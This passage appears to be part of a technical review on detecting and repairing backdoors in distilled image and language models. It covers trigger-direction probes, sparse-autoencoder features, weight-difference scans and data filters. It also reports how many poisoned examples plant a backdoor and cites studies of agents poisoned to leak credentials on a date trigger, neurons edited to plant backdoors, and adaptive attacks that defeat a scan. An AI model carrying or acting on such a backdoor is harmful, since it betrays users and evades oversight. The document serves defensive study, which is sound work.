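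The choice of layer also depends on the trigger. With fixed patches, Karayalçin and colleagues could activate the backdoor from the earliest layers by changing the activations of every piece of the picture, but the summary list generally responded only in later layers. With WaNet and other subtle triggers, information about the trigger reached the summary list earlier, perhaps because each piece of the picture contains enough of the trigger to detect. Tests on two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, gave similar results. A tester who examines only the summary list in an early layer could therefore miss a fixed patch such as a white square.

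### What is possible without the trigger

Finding a trigger direction requires pictures with the trigger, so this method is more useful for explaining a known backdoor than for discovering one. Adversarial examples might substitute for those pictures. For WaNet and a trigger that reduces the picture's range of colours, small adversarial changes that led to the target class often shifted the middle layers along the trigger direction, but this did not happen for a visible patch. Adversarial examples have been reported to favour the target class in models with fewer classes. In the CIFAR-100 models, however, the target class was often no more common among them than several other classes, so this tendency may not help much in models with more classes.

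Karayalçin and colleagues also tried a check that uses only the weights, so it needs no pictures, and it takes about a minute per model. It looks for a class whose output weights line up unusually strongly with what the early layers produce, as they might if a backdoor created a shortcut from the trigger to the target. The check easily detected the two subtle triggers but failed completely on patches, so it would be little use against the white square.

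Language models present the same difficulty. Microsoft's scanner searches for an attention pattern that The Hacker News (2026) describes as a "double triangle", and this pattern appears only when the trigger is in the prompt.

### Altered labels and correct labels leave different traces

A single direction cannot show whether a backdoor uses its own components inside the model or shares those used for ordinary inputs. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, here 131,000. Each feature is usually easier to interpret than a single activation, which tends to mix several concepts.

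They compared a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. For each of the four combinations they calculated the margin, which is the logit of the target class minus the logit of the correct class. In one Gemma model that sorts news articles, with a natural phrase as the trigger, the margin rose by 18.7 in total:

- The trigger alone, in the clean model, added 0.5.
- The poisoned weights alone, on clean text, added almost nothing.
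- The remaining 18.2 appeared only when the poisoned model read the trigger.

This remainder, called the interaction, made up at least 86.6% of the shift for all three kinds of trigger when the attacker altered the labels.

The same calculation needs only logits, so it also works for a distilled student if the clean reference student replaces the clean model. It distinguishes a backdoor from a patch that affects every model, which produces a large trigger effect, and from a student biased towards frogs in general, which produces a large weight effect.

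Zeng and colleagues then took the 60 features that contributed most to the shift in each attack and sorted them into types by when they were active. For each type, the table gives one example feature, that feature's average activation in the four conditions, and the number of features of that type across the three kinds of trigger.

| Feature type | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean text | Poisoned model, trigger | Altered labels (of 180) | Correct labels (of 180) |
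|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 91 | 38 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 42 | 33 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 32 | 74 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 15 | 35 |

When the attacker altered the labels, about half of the features were active almost only while the poisoned model read the trigger. When the labels were correct, the backdoor relied more on features that the model also used for ordinary text. A likely reason is that a model can fit a wrong label only by using the trigger, so it learns a separate response to the trigger. With correct labels, the trigger appears alongside other evidence for the target class, so the model can attach it to features it already has.

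The difference is probably real, but "mixed" is a leftover category for features that did not meet the rules for the other three. To count as an interaction feature, a feature must be more than about twice as active in the poisoned model with the trigger present as in any other condition. The mixed feature in the table narrowly misses that threshold, so some mixed features may be weaker interaction features.

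It is unclear which pattern Ma and colleagues' attack would produce, because the labels on the poisoned deer look wrong to a person but match the teacher's predictions. The student might learn a separate response to the white square or attach the square to features it also uses for real frogs. Testing this would take more work than the margin calculation, because an autoencoder learns the activations of one model. The clean and poisoned models in this study started from the same pretrained weights, but two students that started from different random weights would need separate autoencoders, and their features might not correspond.

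### Why the difference matters for defences

The two patterns may explain why some defences work against only one kind of attack. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Zeng and colleagues found that BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average attack success rate to 17% and 16% when the labels were altered, but left it at about 90% when the labels were correct. A third defence, RepGuard, left the rate at 92% with altered labels and reduced it to 31% with correct ones. A tester who applies one defence and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the model had no backdoor.

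They also reset suspicious features to their values in a trusted model while the poisoned model was running. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, this reduced the attack success rate to 15.4% or less in all 54 combinations of model, dataset and attack. With only the public pretrained model as the reference, the highest remaining rate was 28.2%. These results support the idea that the features help cause the behaviour, and suggest that the pretrained model can often replace a clean fine-tuned model as the reference.

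Zeng and colleagues ranked features by how much each one's activations on incoming inputs differed from its activations on a small clean set. This ranking did not use the trigger or target directly, but it helps only if some of the incoming inputs contain the trigger. They also reported the lowest attack success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate and would have to choose the settings without it, so results in practice would probably be somewhat worse.

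### Reading a trigger from the weights

If the student started from a known checkpoint, the tester may be able to find part of the trigger without running the student. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, demonstrated this on small language models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further from an existing model. The models answered questions about capital cities, and the questions often suggested a wrong answer. The models normally gave the right capital, but agreed with the user if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The training data also paired similar opening phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", with correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual opening phrases would fail.

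The method assumes that a model which has learned to watch for a token must have changed the weights that read this token, and works as follows:

1. Subtract a trusted model's weights from the suspect's. The trusted model is normally a clean fine-tuned version of the same base model.
2. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and record what each token looks like on entering each layer. This takes less than 15 minutes for 50,000 tokens, and the tester can reuse the results.
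3. Multiply each token's recorded numbers by the weight difference and measure the length of the result. A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer reads that token.
4. Compare each token's score with its scores in ordinary clean models.
5. Take each token's highest standardised score across the early layers, ignore punctuation and short fragments, and return the token that ranks first.

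Token k's raw score is the average length of ΔW·x(k) over the matrices that multiply a layer's input, where ΔW is the weight difference and x(k) is the token's recorded activations.

The fourth step is essential because fine-tuning changes how a model reads some tokens much more than others, whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore used at least five clean fine-tuned models, calculated the scores for every pair, and found each token's mean μ and standard deviation s. The standardised score is

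z = (raw score − μ)/s

The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Token | Raw score in the suspect | Mean in clean pairs | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| France | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| ledger | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 6.0 |

"Ledger" has the lowest raw score but the highest standardised score. In the actual test, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The tester can then run the model, preferably in isolation, on likely phrases containing that word to confirm the backdoor.

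Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. It returned a token from the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models for each. In a smaller comparison, the method found the trigger in all three models with standardisation and in none without it.

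Attackers who know the method can defeat it, and against the two strongest adaptive attacks Khilar tried, it recovered no triggers at all.

### False alarms and the right clean models

The same scores provide a simple test for backdoors. The tester flags a model if its highest score exceeds every score from a reserved set of clean models. At first the test flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean models. This removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model in the experiment.

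Six clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. By Carter and Woolson's formula, no false alarms in six trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. Learning from a teacher's probabilities may also change the weights differently from learning from labels, so clean students distilled from the same teacher, starting from the same checkpoint as the suspect, should be a better comparison group than ordinary fine-tuned models.

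Clean fine-tuned models may also be better than the base model for the subtraction in the first step. In an earlier experiment with three models and a different trigger, the trigger word "protocol" had raw ranks of 1, 2 and 1 when Khilar subtracted a clean fine-tuned model, and 1, 3 and 5 when the base model was subtracted instead.

If a student started from random weights and the developer saved them, the tester could in principle use them as the base. But such a student changes far more during training than a fine-tuned one, and the second step would not work because an untrained network does not yet represent its inputs usefully. Clean students trained from the same starting weights might help, though Khilar's results provide no evidence either way.

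### A trace of the trigger, not its mechanism

A high-scoring token suggests where fine-tuning changed the weights, but those weights need not produce the backdoor. Khilar reset every weight that the method had scanned to its base-model value, and the attack success rate was still 0.97. The changes in those weights therefore correlate with the trigger but are not the mechanism behind the target behaviour.

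Other tests suggest that the mechanism has several copies or can work through several routes. Resetting any four consecutive layers did not stop the backdoor. Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models before it failed. The trace can also outlast the backdoor. Further training completely removed one model's backdoor, but its trigger still ranked first.

A positive scan is thus a reason to test the student with the recovered word, and only that test can show whether the backdoor works. The word can be useful even if the mechanism isn't fully understood. In six models, deleting it from prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 and left clean accuracy at 0.88. Editing the early layers to ignore the word reduced the success rate slightly less, to 0.10, and lowered accuracy by about two points.

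All of these models had at most half a billion parameters, and they learned one artificial task in which 12.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger. Khilar notes that the AUC of another weights-only detector fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The TrojAI programme also found weight analysis less reliable on large models. The method is most promising for small students, which are common in distillation, but even for these the evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning rather than distillation.

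### Comparing a student with its declared original

Someone can also add a backdoor after distillation by altering the finished student. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes an attack from November 2026 that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without training. Neither the teacher nor the distillation data would contain a trace of it. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique maliciously.

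Microsoft advises organisations to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes the company as saying that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights "broadly and diffusely". An implant of this kind instead changes a few weight vectors by a large amount. If most of a layer's 5,000 neurons had changed by about 0.1% and eight had changed by 40%, those eight would stand out in a simple list of the largest changes.

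Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to inspect the weights. However, Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says that reliable detection requires the unmodified original and that no scan can prove a model safe. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam points out in ITPro that Microsoft gave no detection or false alarm rates. An attacker could also try to spread the changes more evenly.

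This check looks for a different pattern from Khilar's. A backdoor learned from poisoned examples comes from ordinary training, so its changes may be as widespread as a clean student's, and a list of unusually altered neurons could easily miss it. Khilar's scan covers only the weights that receive input in the early attention and processing layers. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu that targets the built-in memory of some recent models and changed about 0.02% of the parameters in one experiment. A full comparison should include every part of the model.

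The best model to compare a distilled student with depends on what the tester wants to find. Comparing the student with its starting checkpoint shows everything that changed during distillation, and many of those changes are harmless. A copy that the developer saved immediately after training is better for finding later tampering. If nobody has updated the student since, the two files should be identical, so any changed weight needs an explanation.

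The original must also be genuine. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the one its publisher released. If a model has no signature, its users should record its integrity as an open risk. Shang and Chen (2026) propose cryptographic proofs that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only within agreed limits. The choice of limit would matter, because a cap on the number of changed weights might still allow an edit to ten neurons.

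None of these file checks would expose the white-square backdoor. The student learned it during distillation, so the developer's original copy contains it too. A valid signature would only show that nobody had changed the model after it was signed.

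## Filtering the distillation data and retraining the student

A developer who finds a backdoor like the white square still needs a working student. The obvious way to get one is to remove the poisoned pictures and distil again. No filter is certain to find every poisoned picture, so the developer first needs to know how many can stay in the data without the student learning the backdoor again.

### How much poison is enough

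In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning a language model gets harder as its training set grows. Earlier studies had implied that it does, by assuming that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the largest models trained on far more clean text.

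Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

Other behaviours seem to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) to leak the user's credentials once the date reached a certain year. They counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%. In 161 training runs, the backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples.

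Near that boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same mixture of data had almost identical final training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer who filters the data and retrains one student could therefore get a clean result by luck.

The proportion of clean examples affected how selective the backdoor was. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors produced the target behaviour on no more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

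Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the clean training that turns a model into an agent. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary file path, their 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. In a single run with the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, it was 1.4%, so 250 documents is not a general threshold.

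The share of poison can matter too. *Pick Your Poison: Learning to Select Poison Sets for Stronger LLM Backdoor Attacks* (September 2026, not the similarly titled paper by Lukas and Kerschbaum) reports that doubling the clean data stopped an attack when every training step used the whole dataset. With the usual small random batches, some of the poisoned behaviour remained.

The table compares these results with two from earlier sections.

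| Model and backdoor | Amount that worked | Amount that failed or barely worked |
|---|---|---|
| Language models trained from scratch, gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | 100 documents |
| Fine-tuned agent, leaked credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Often about 1,000 examples | Fewer than 750 |
| Agent poisoned in pretraining, rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 0.1% of the text, but on only 10.5% of prompts | 2,500 documents |
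| Qwen student of a backdoored teacher, refusal after "tq" (Sumit and colleagues) | 150 prompts | 60 prompts |
| CIFAR-10 student of a clean teacher, white square (Ma and colleagues) | 500 pictures | Not tested |

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned examples that it catches. If the attacker plants N poisoned examples and the student can tolerate k, the recall must be at least 1 − k/N. If k is 100, the filter must catch 60% of 250 poisoned examples, 96% of 2,500 or 99.6% of 25,000. The developer normally knows neither N nor k, and Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. Their poisoned examples were mostly ordinary-looking prose, with little for a filter to detect.

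### Why a small amount can work

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) analyses a model that chooses between two classes. The attacker picks a share ρ of the training examples, adds the same trigger η to each input and gives them all the target label. The main quantity is statistical risk, the model's expected prediction loss averaged over the training sets it might have received. An attack succeeds if the poisoned model's risk, on both clean and triggered inputs, is at most a constant multiple of a clean model's risk on clean inputs.

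The result of poisoning depends on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. If the trigger moves inputs to a region where clean inputs are common, the model has to give different answers to similar inputs. If it moves them to a region with no clean inputs, the model can learn the target answer there without making more mistakes elsewhere. The best direction for the attacker is therefore the one in which clean data become rare fastest.

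The corners of handwritten digit images are almost always black, so even a faint grey pixel there would be unusual, whereas the corners of colour photographs vary widely. Wang, Kundu and colleagues show that when clean data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can be enough for a backdoor.

The analysis covers triggers that add the same numbers to every input, which excludes warping and, strictly speaking, a white square that replaces the original pixels. The constant in the definition of a successful attack can also be large, so an attack that meets the definition may still leave a model that makes noticeably more mistakes.

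### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

A more conspicuous trigger in the training data should be easier to learn, but it does not always produce a stronger backdoor. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied linear classifiers on two bell-shaped clusters of data, with about as many input dimensions as training examples. The attacker trains with a trigger of strength α but later uses one of fixed strength. The main quantity is the alignment, which measures how strongly the learned weights respond to the trigger's direction. For a squared loss it is approximately

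alignment = Aα/(B + Cα²)

where A, B and C depend on the data and the share of poison. Take A = 0.29, B = 2 and C = 0.195, which are illustrative values for 5% poison. The alignment is 0.13 at α = 1, 0.23 at α = 3.2 and 0.13 again at α = 10. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that a small weight is enough, and that small weight responds only slightly to the weaker trigger used later.

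Flynn and colleagues found similar behavior in ResNet-18 models trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger in the corner. As the training trigger became stronger, the attack success rate rose and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising.

A bright white square can still be harmful, because a trigger's effect on the classifier's score is the alignment multiplied by the trigger's strength at test time. If the attacker uses the same strength in training and testing, the effects in the example are 0.13, 0.74 and 1.35, so the attack keeps getting stronger. It weakens only when the training trigger is stronger than the one the attacker can use later, for instance when a sticker on a real stop sign has to be small. Ma and colleagues used the same white square in training and testing.

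The exact formula applies only to linear models with a squared loss, and it assumes the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the two classes. The results for other losses are less complete.

### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, added the simplest possible form of feature learning to a linear classifier:

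f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The first and last terms form an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term can detect a pattern in the direction u, and β controls how much it contributes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of the examples in one class and changes their labels. The main quantity is the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen attack success rate.

For the linear classifier, the success rate depends on πα² when there is little poison, so the required α is proportional to π^(−1/2). For the model with a detector, it depends on πα⁴, because the learned value of β grows with πα² and the squared term contributes another factor of α². The required α is then proportional to π^(−1/4). Reducing the poison to a hundredth of its original amount requires a trigger ten times stronger for the linear classifier, but only 3.2 times stronger for the model with a detector.

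Seddik and Seddik align the detector with the trigger in advance instead of letting training find the direction. In a separate check, training found a direction with 60% to 95% of the maximum overlap. For their main tests on image datasets, they replaced the images with artificial points that had the same averages and covariances. A test with an ordinary neural network also supported the general conclusion that feature learning lowers the trigger strength needed.

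They present the result as a possible explanation for the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found. The theory helps to explain why a small share of poisoned examples can work, but not why the same 250 documents worked at every size. At a fixed trigger strength, both formulas require a fixed share of poisoned examples, so their number would still grow with the dataset. For the number to stay the same while the dataset grew a hundredfold, the trigger would have to become 3.2 times stronger.

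The three theories mostly agree about which triggers are dangerous. Flynn and colleagues also find that the most damaging direction is the one in which clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik write the opposite, that triggers work more easily where the data vary a lot, but their formula for trigger strength gives the same answer as the other two papers. A developer could therefore look for triggers in the parts of a picture that rarely change in trusted data. None of the theories includes a distillation teacher, so they cannot be used to predict how many altered deer pictures a student with a clean teacher would tolerate.

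### Filtering by the student's activations

Some filters examine a network's activations instead of the pictures. The developer trains a student on the suspect data, records its activations in the last hidden layer, and compares them across all the pictures labelled "frog". If the student has learned the white square, patched deer should produce different activations from real frogs, even though the student labels both "frog". In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) observed such a difference in a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, where triggered pictures formed a group far from the clean ones.

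Activation clustering divides the pictures with each label into two groups according to their activations. A small, clearly separate group is suspicious. The spectral-signature method calculates an outlier score for each picture:

score = ((a(x) − ā)·v)²

Here a(x) is the picture's list of activations, ā is the average of a(x) over all pictures with the same label, and v is the unit vector along which those pictures' activations vary most. The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

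Suppose eight real frogs have activations (2, 1) and two patched deer have activations (2, 6). The average is (2, 2), and v is (0, 1) because only the second number varies. Each frog's score is (1 − 2)² = 1, and each deer's is (6 − 2)² = 16, so the filter removes the deer first.

With eight deer instead of two, the average becomes (2, 3.5) and every picture scores 6.25, so the scores no longer separate the two groups. This is a realistic concern because Ma and colleagues' default CIFAR-10 dataset contained as many altered deer as real frogs. Clustering might still find two groups, but their sizes would not show which one was poisoned. A person could probably identify it by looking at a few pictures from each group, since the altered deer still look like deer.

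The clean teacher's activations are less suitable for these filters because the altered deer images it mistakes for frogs may also produce activations like those of real frogs.

Activation filters work only if poisoned examples produce noticeably different activations from clean ones, which an attacker can often prevent. A filter that flags nothing is therefore weaker evidence of clean data than a trusted record of where the pictures came from.

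### Checking whether the teacher's label is stable

Another filter uses the clean teacher directly. Ma and colleagues proposed it for their own attack but did not test it, and no later test against that attack appears to have been published. It would work as follows:

1. Make several slightly changed versions of each picture, for example by shifting, blurring or compressing it.
2. Run the clean teacher on the original and the changed versions.
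3. Reject the picture if the teacher's answer changes too often.

The filter assumes that small adversarial changes are fragile, as they were in the attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues retested. A clear picture of a frog should keep its label.

Huo and Wolter describe a related filter, FCT, based on the finding that poisoned pictures are more sensitive to transformations than clean ones. FCT compares the pictures' features, while the proposed filter compares a clean teacher's answers, so success with one would not prove that the other works.

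The proposed filter will probably miss many of the cat-like Chihuahuas made by BigGAN, and it will reject some ordinary pictures near the boundary between classes. An attacker who knows about the filter could also choose pictures that pass it.

A developer can measure the false rejection rate by running the filter on trusted pictures. False rejections usually do little harm in distillation because the teacher can label replacement pictures. If the filter rejects 10% of 50,000 clean pictures, the developer loses 5,000 pictures but no human labelling. The filter can therefore be quite strict, as long as it doesn't remove most of one class's pictures or unusual examples that the student needs.

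Poisoned images that the filter misses are a more serious problem. If the filter catches 90% of the 5,000 altered deer images, the remaining 500 could still be enough to plant the backdoor, and they would be the ones whose wrong labels are most stable. The filtered data should therefore be treated as suspect until several new students trained on it have passed testing.

### Distilling a new student

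When the teacher is clean, the most reliable repair is to discard the student and distil a new one from random weights on trusted inputs. The developer should recompute the teacher's outputs, because an attacker could have altered stored copies.

An accurate enough clean reference student can serve as the replacement. The difficulty is usually finding enough trusted inputs.

*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder case, in which the defender has only a poisoned encoder and a small clean dataset. An encoder turns pictures into features that other models use. Distillation reduced the average attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51% and lowered accuracy by 6.35%.

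Han and colleagues compared three ways to start the new student. A copy of the poisoned encoder keeps its useful features but also its backdoor. An untrained network has no backdoor but learns poor features from so little data. The best compromise was to train an untrained network on the clean data before distilling into it. A developer with a clean teacher could use the same approach, and should get better results because the teacher does not need to be repaired first.

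### Neural attention distillation

If there is too little trusted data to train a good new student, the developer can try to repair the old one. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, introduced a repair method that itself uses distillation. Here the compromised model is the student, and its teacher is a copy of the same model after some clean training:

1. Copy the compromised model and fine-tune the copy on a small amount of clean, labelled data.
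2. Keep the copy fixed and use it as the teacher.
3. Train the original compromised model on the same data, so that it gives the correct labels and its attention maps match the teacher's.

An attention map shows how active a layer is at each position in a picture. A convolutional layer has many channels, each with its own grid of activations. Li and colleagues compute the map by squaring the activations at each position and adding the squares across channels. If a layer has two channels with activations of 1 and −2 in the bottom right corner, the map's value there is 1² + (−2)² = 5.

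The method then compares the teacher's map A_T with the student's map A_S at each chosen layer:

attention loss = ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖

The bars mean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Dividing each map by its length makes the comparison depend on where the layer is active, not on how active it is overall. Suppose the teacher's map is (3, 4, 0, 0) and the student's is (3, 4, 0, 12). After division they are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and about (0.23, 0.31, 0, 0.92), and the loss is about 1.11. Training reduces the student's relative activity in the last position. The full loss is the cross-entropy with the correct label plus β times the sum of the attention losses.

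The repair data contain no white squares, so this loss does not directly train the student to ignore them. It can weaken the backdoor only by changing weights that the backdoor shares with normal classification. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary data augmentation may help by accident, for example when black borders added to an image resemble a black-and-white trigger.

The next table gives their average results over six attacks, using 5% of the clean training data. Five attacks were on CIFAR-10 and one was on street signs. Mode connectivity repair looks for a cleaner model along a path between two sets of weights.

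| Repair | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 25.6% | 79.8% |
| Neural attention distillation | 7.2% | 80.8% |

Neural attention distillation was the best method on average, but the remaining attack success rate varied from 2.5% to 19.6%. The researchers chose a different β for each attack. A developer who does not know the attack can't tune the method this way, so these results are probably optimistic.

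### Later tests of repair

Huo and Wolter tested neural attention distillation again in 2025, also with 5% clean data. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate from 94.4% to 12.0%, hardly better than the 13.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On street signs, one attack still worked on 63.9% of triggered pictures. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate fell to 3.3%, but clean accuracy dropped from 71.6% to 60.8%.

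The results for the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues are the most relevant to the white-square student, because that attack also combines a trigger with altered pictures. ANP removes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in their weights, and FT-SAM fine-tunes the model in a way that reduces unusually large weights.

| Repair | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
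|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 92.3% | 84.4% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.4% | 86.5% | 21.2% | 59.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 42.1% | 91.1% | 16.6% | 64.7% |
| Neural attention distillation | 44.9% | 88.5% | 10.2% | 60.9% |
| ANP | 4.6% | 88.0% | 93.1% | 70.4% |
| FT-SAM | 81.4% | 90.4% | 27.1% | 61.0% |
| NT-ML | 1.9% | 88.8% | 9.7% | 66.3% |

A defense that works on one dataset may fail on another. ANP almost removed the backdoor on CIFAR-10 but left it fully working on CIFAR-100, where the model's high clean accuracy might have reassured a developer who could not test the trigger.

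NT-ML, Huo and Wolter's own method, did best here. It first trains a model on the suspect data in the usual way, then trains a second model on the probabilities the first one gives to every class except the labelled one. In their BadNets model, the correct class was among the two most probable for more than 80% of triggered pictures, so these probabilities contain information about the right answer. The two models then learn from each other on clean pictures. The method needs the original training data as well as clean data, and when used against this attack it lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 6.5 points.

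A developer with a clean teacher could adapt neural attention distillation by using that teacher, or a clean reference student, in place of the fine-tuned copy. This might avoid copying a backdoor that fine-tuning had not fully removed, but it still needs testing. The models can have different numbers of channels as long as their attention maps have the same height and width, because each map sums over all the channels.

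### The Anti-BAD challenge and other results from 2026

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) tested repairs for language models. Entrants had no access to the training data, no knowledge of the triggers and no clean reference models (*Tasks and Application Scenarios*). They received three backdoored models per task (*Starter Kit*), and the organisers had poisoned each one by a different, undisclosed method (*Call for participants*).

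The final score was the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor mitigation. The winning team, AIST_ICT, scored 90.98. Models trained on clean data scored 87.45, and a simple baseline that averaged the weights of the backdoored models scored 81.15. A backdoored model can therefore be repaired well without knowing the trigger, at least when several versions of the model are available.

The results were less even across tasks. On the second multilingual task, the winner scored 76.21, the clean models 71.14 and the baseline 62.44. A score of about 76 could mean 95% usefulness and 61% mitigation, or the reverse, so we can't tell from it how much of the backdoor remained. The clean models' low score suggests the task itself was difficult. On the second classification task, the winner scored 95.83 and the baseline only 75.20, so averaging left considerable room for improvement.

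Averaging works best when only one of several models has each backdoor, because the backdoor's contribution shrinks as more models are averaged. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested averaging on a backdoor designed to activate when models are merged. The attack success rate was 91.67% with two models, 16.67% with four and zero with six. A developer with one suspect student can average it only with clean students that started from the same weights, because the neurons of other students would not line up with its own.

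Developers often quantise a small student, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, and some hope that this also damages a backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on vision-language models after AI agents had written backdoors directly into their weights, and found that quantisation was not a dependable repair. One content-moderation model still had an attack success rate of 100% after quantisation and worked almost normally on clean inputs. In other models, quantisation removed the backdoor but left the model useless, for instance because it classified every input as safe. The original models still worked after quantisation, so a sudden loss of quality can be a warning sign of a backdoor.

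Further training on clean data is also unreliable. It slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, but the agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied survived three stages of clean training. When a language model's teacher is suspect, difference-gated distillation addresses the teacher's outputs but would not correct the poisoned inputs considered here.

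### Repair or start again?

The choice depends mainly on whether the teacher is trustworthy, how much trusted data the developer has, and whether anyone knows the trigger.

| Situation | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Clean teacher and enough trusted inputs | Discard the suspect and distil a new student |
| Clean teacher, few trusted inputs, known trigger | Repair the suspect, but keep it only if it passes new tests |
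| Clean teacher, few trusted inputs, unknown trigger | Use the teacher itself while collecting more inputs |
| Teacher in doubt | Replace or clear the teacher before distilling again |

"Enough" means that a new student reaches the accuracy its users need. The developer should set this minimum before comparing the models. If a new student meets it, the developer should prefer that student to a repaired one, even if the repaired one is slightly more accurate on clean data (by two points, for example), because the repaired one may still have a backdoor.

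Repair makes more sense when the trigger is known, because the developer can measure the attack success rate before and after. The tests should include patterns similar to the trigger and place the trigger in new positions, in case alternative triggers still work. If the trigger is unknown, the developer can measure how much the repair reduced accuracy but not whether it removed the backdoor. The clean teacher may be slower and more expensive to run than the student, but it can do the same job until a new student is ready.

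## Judging what a positive or negative test proves

A detector can classify most student models correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose 1 student in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of backdoored students and 5% of clean ones. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 students.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
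| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All students | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged students, or 15%, have a backdoor. A pass lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.1%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A backdoored student is 90/5 = 18 times as likely as a clean one to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18, from 1:99 to 18:99. The starting odds matter as much as the detector. If the distillation data came from a collection known to have been tampered with, the tester might start from 20%, and the same flag would raise that to 82%. There are no good figures for how common backdoored students are, so the tester should state the starting probability and show how the answer changes with it.

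### A second test

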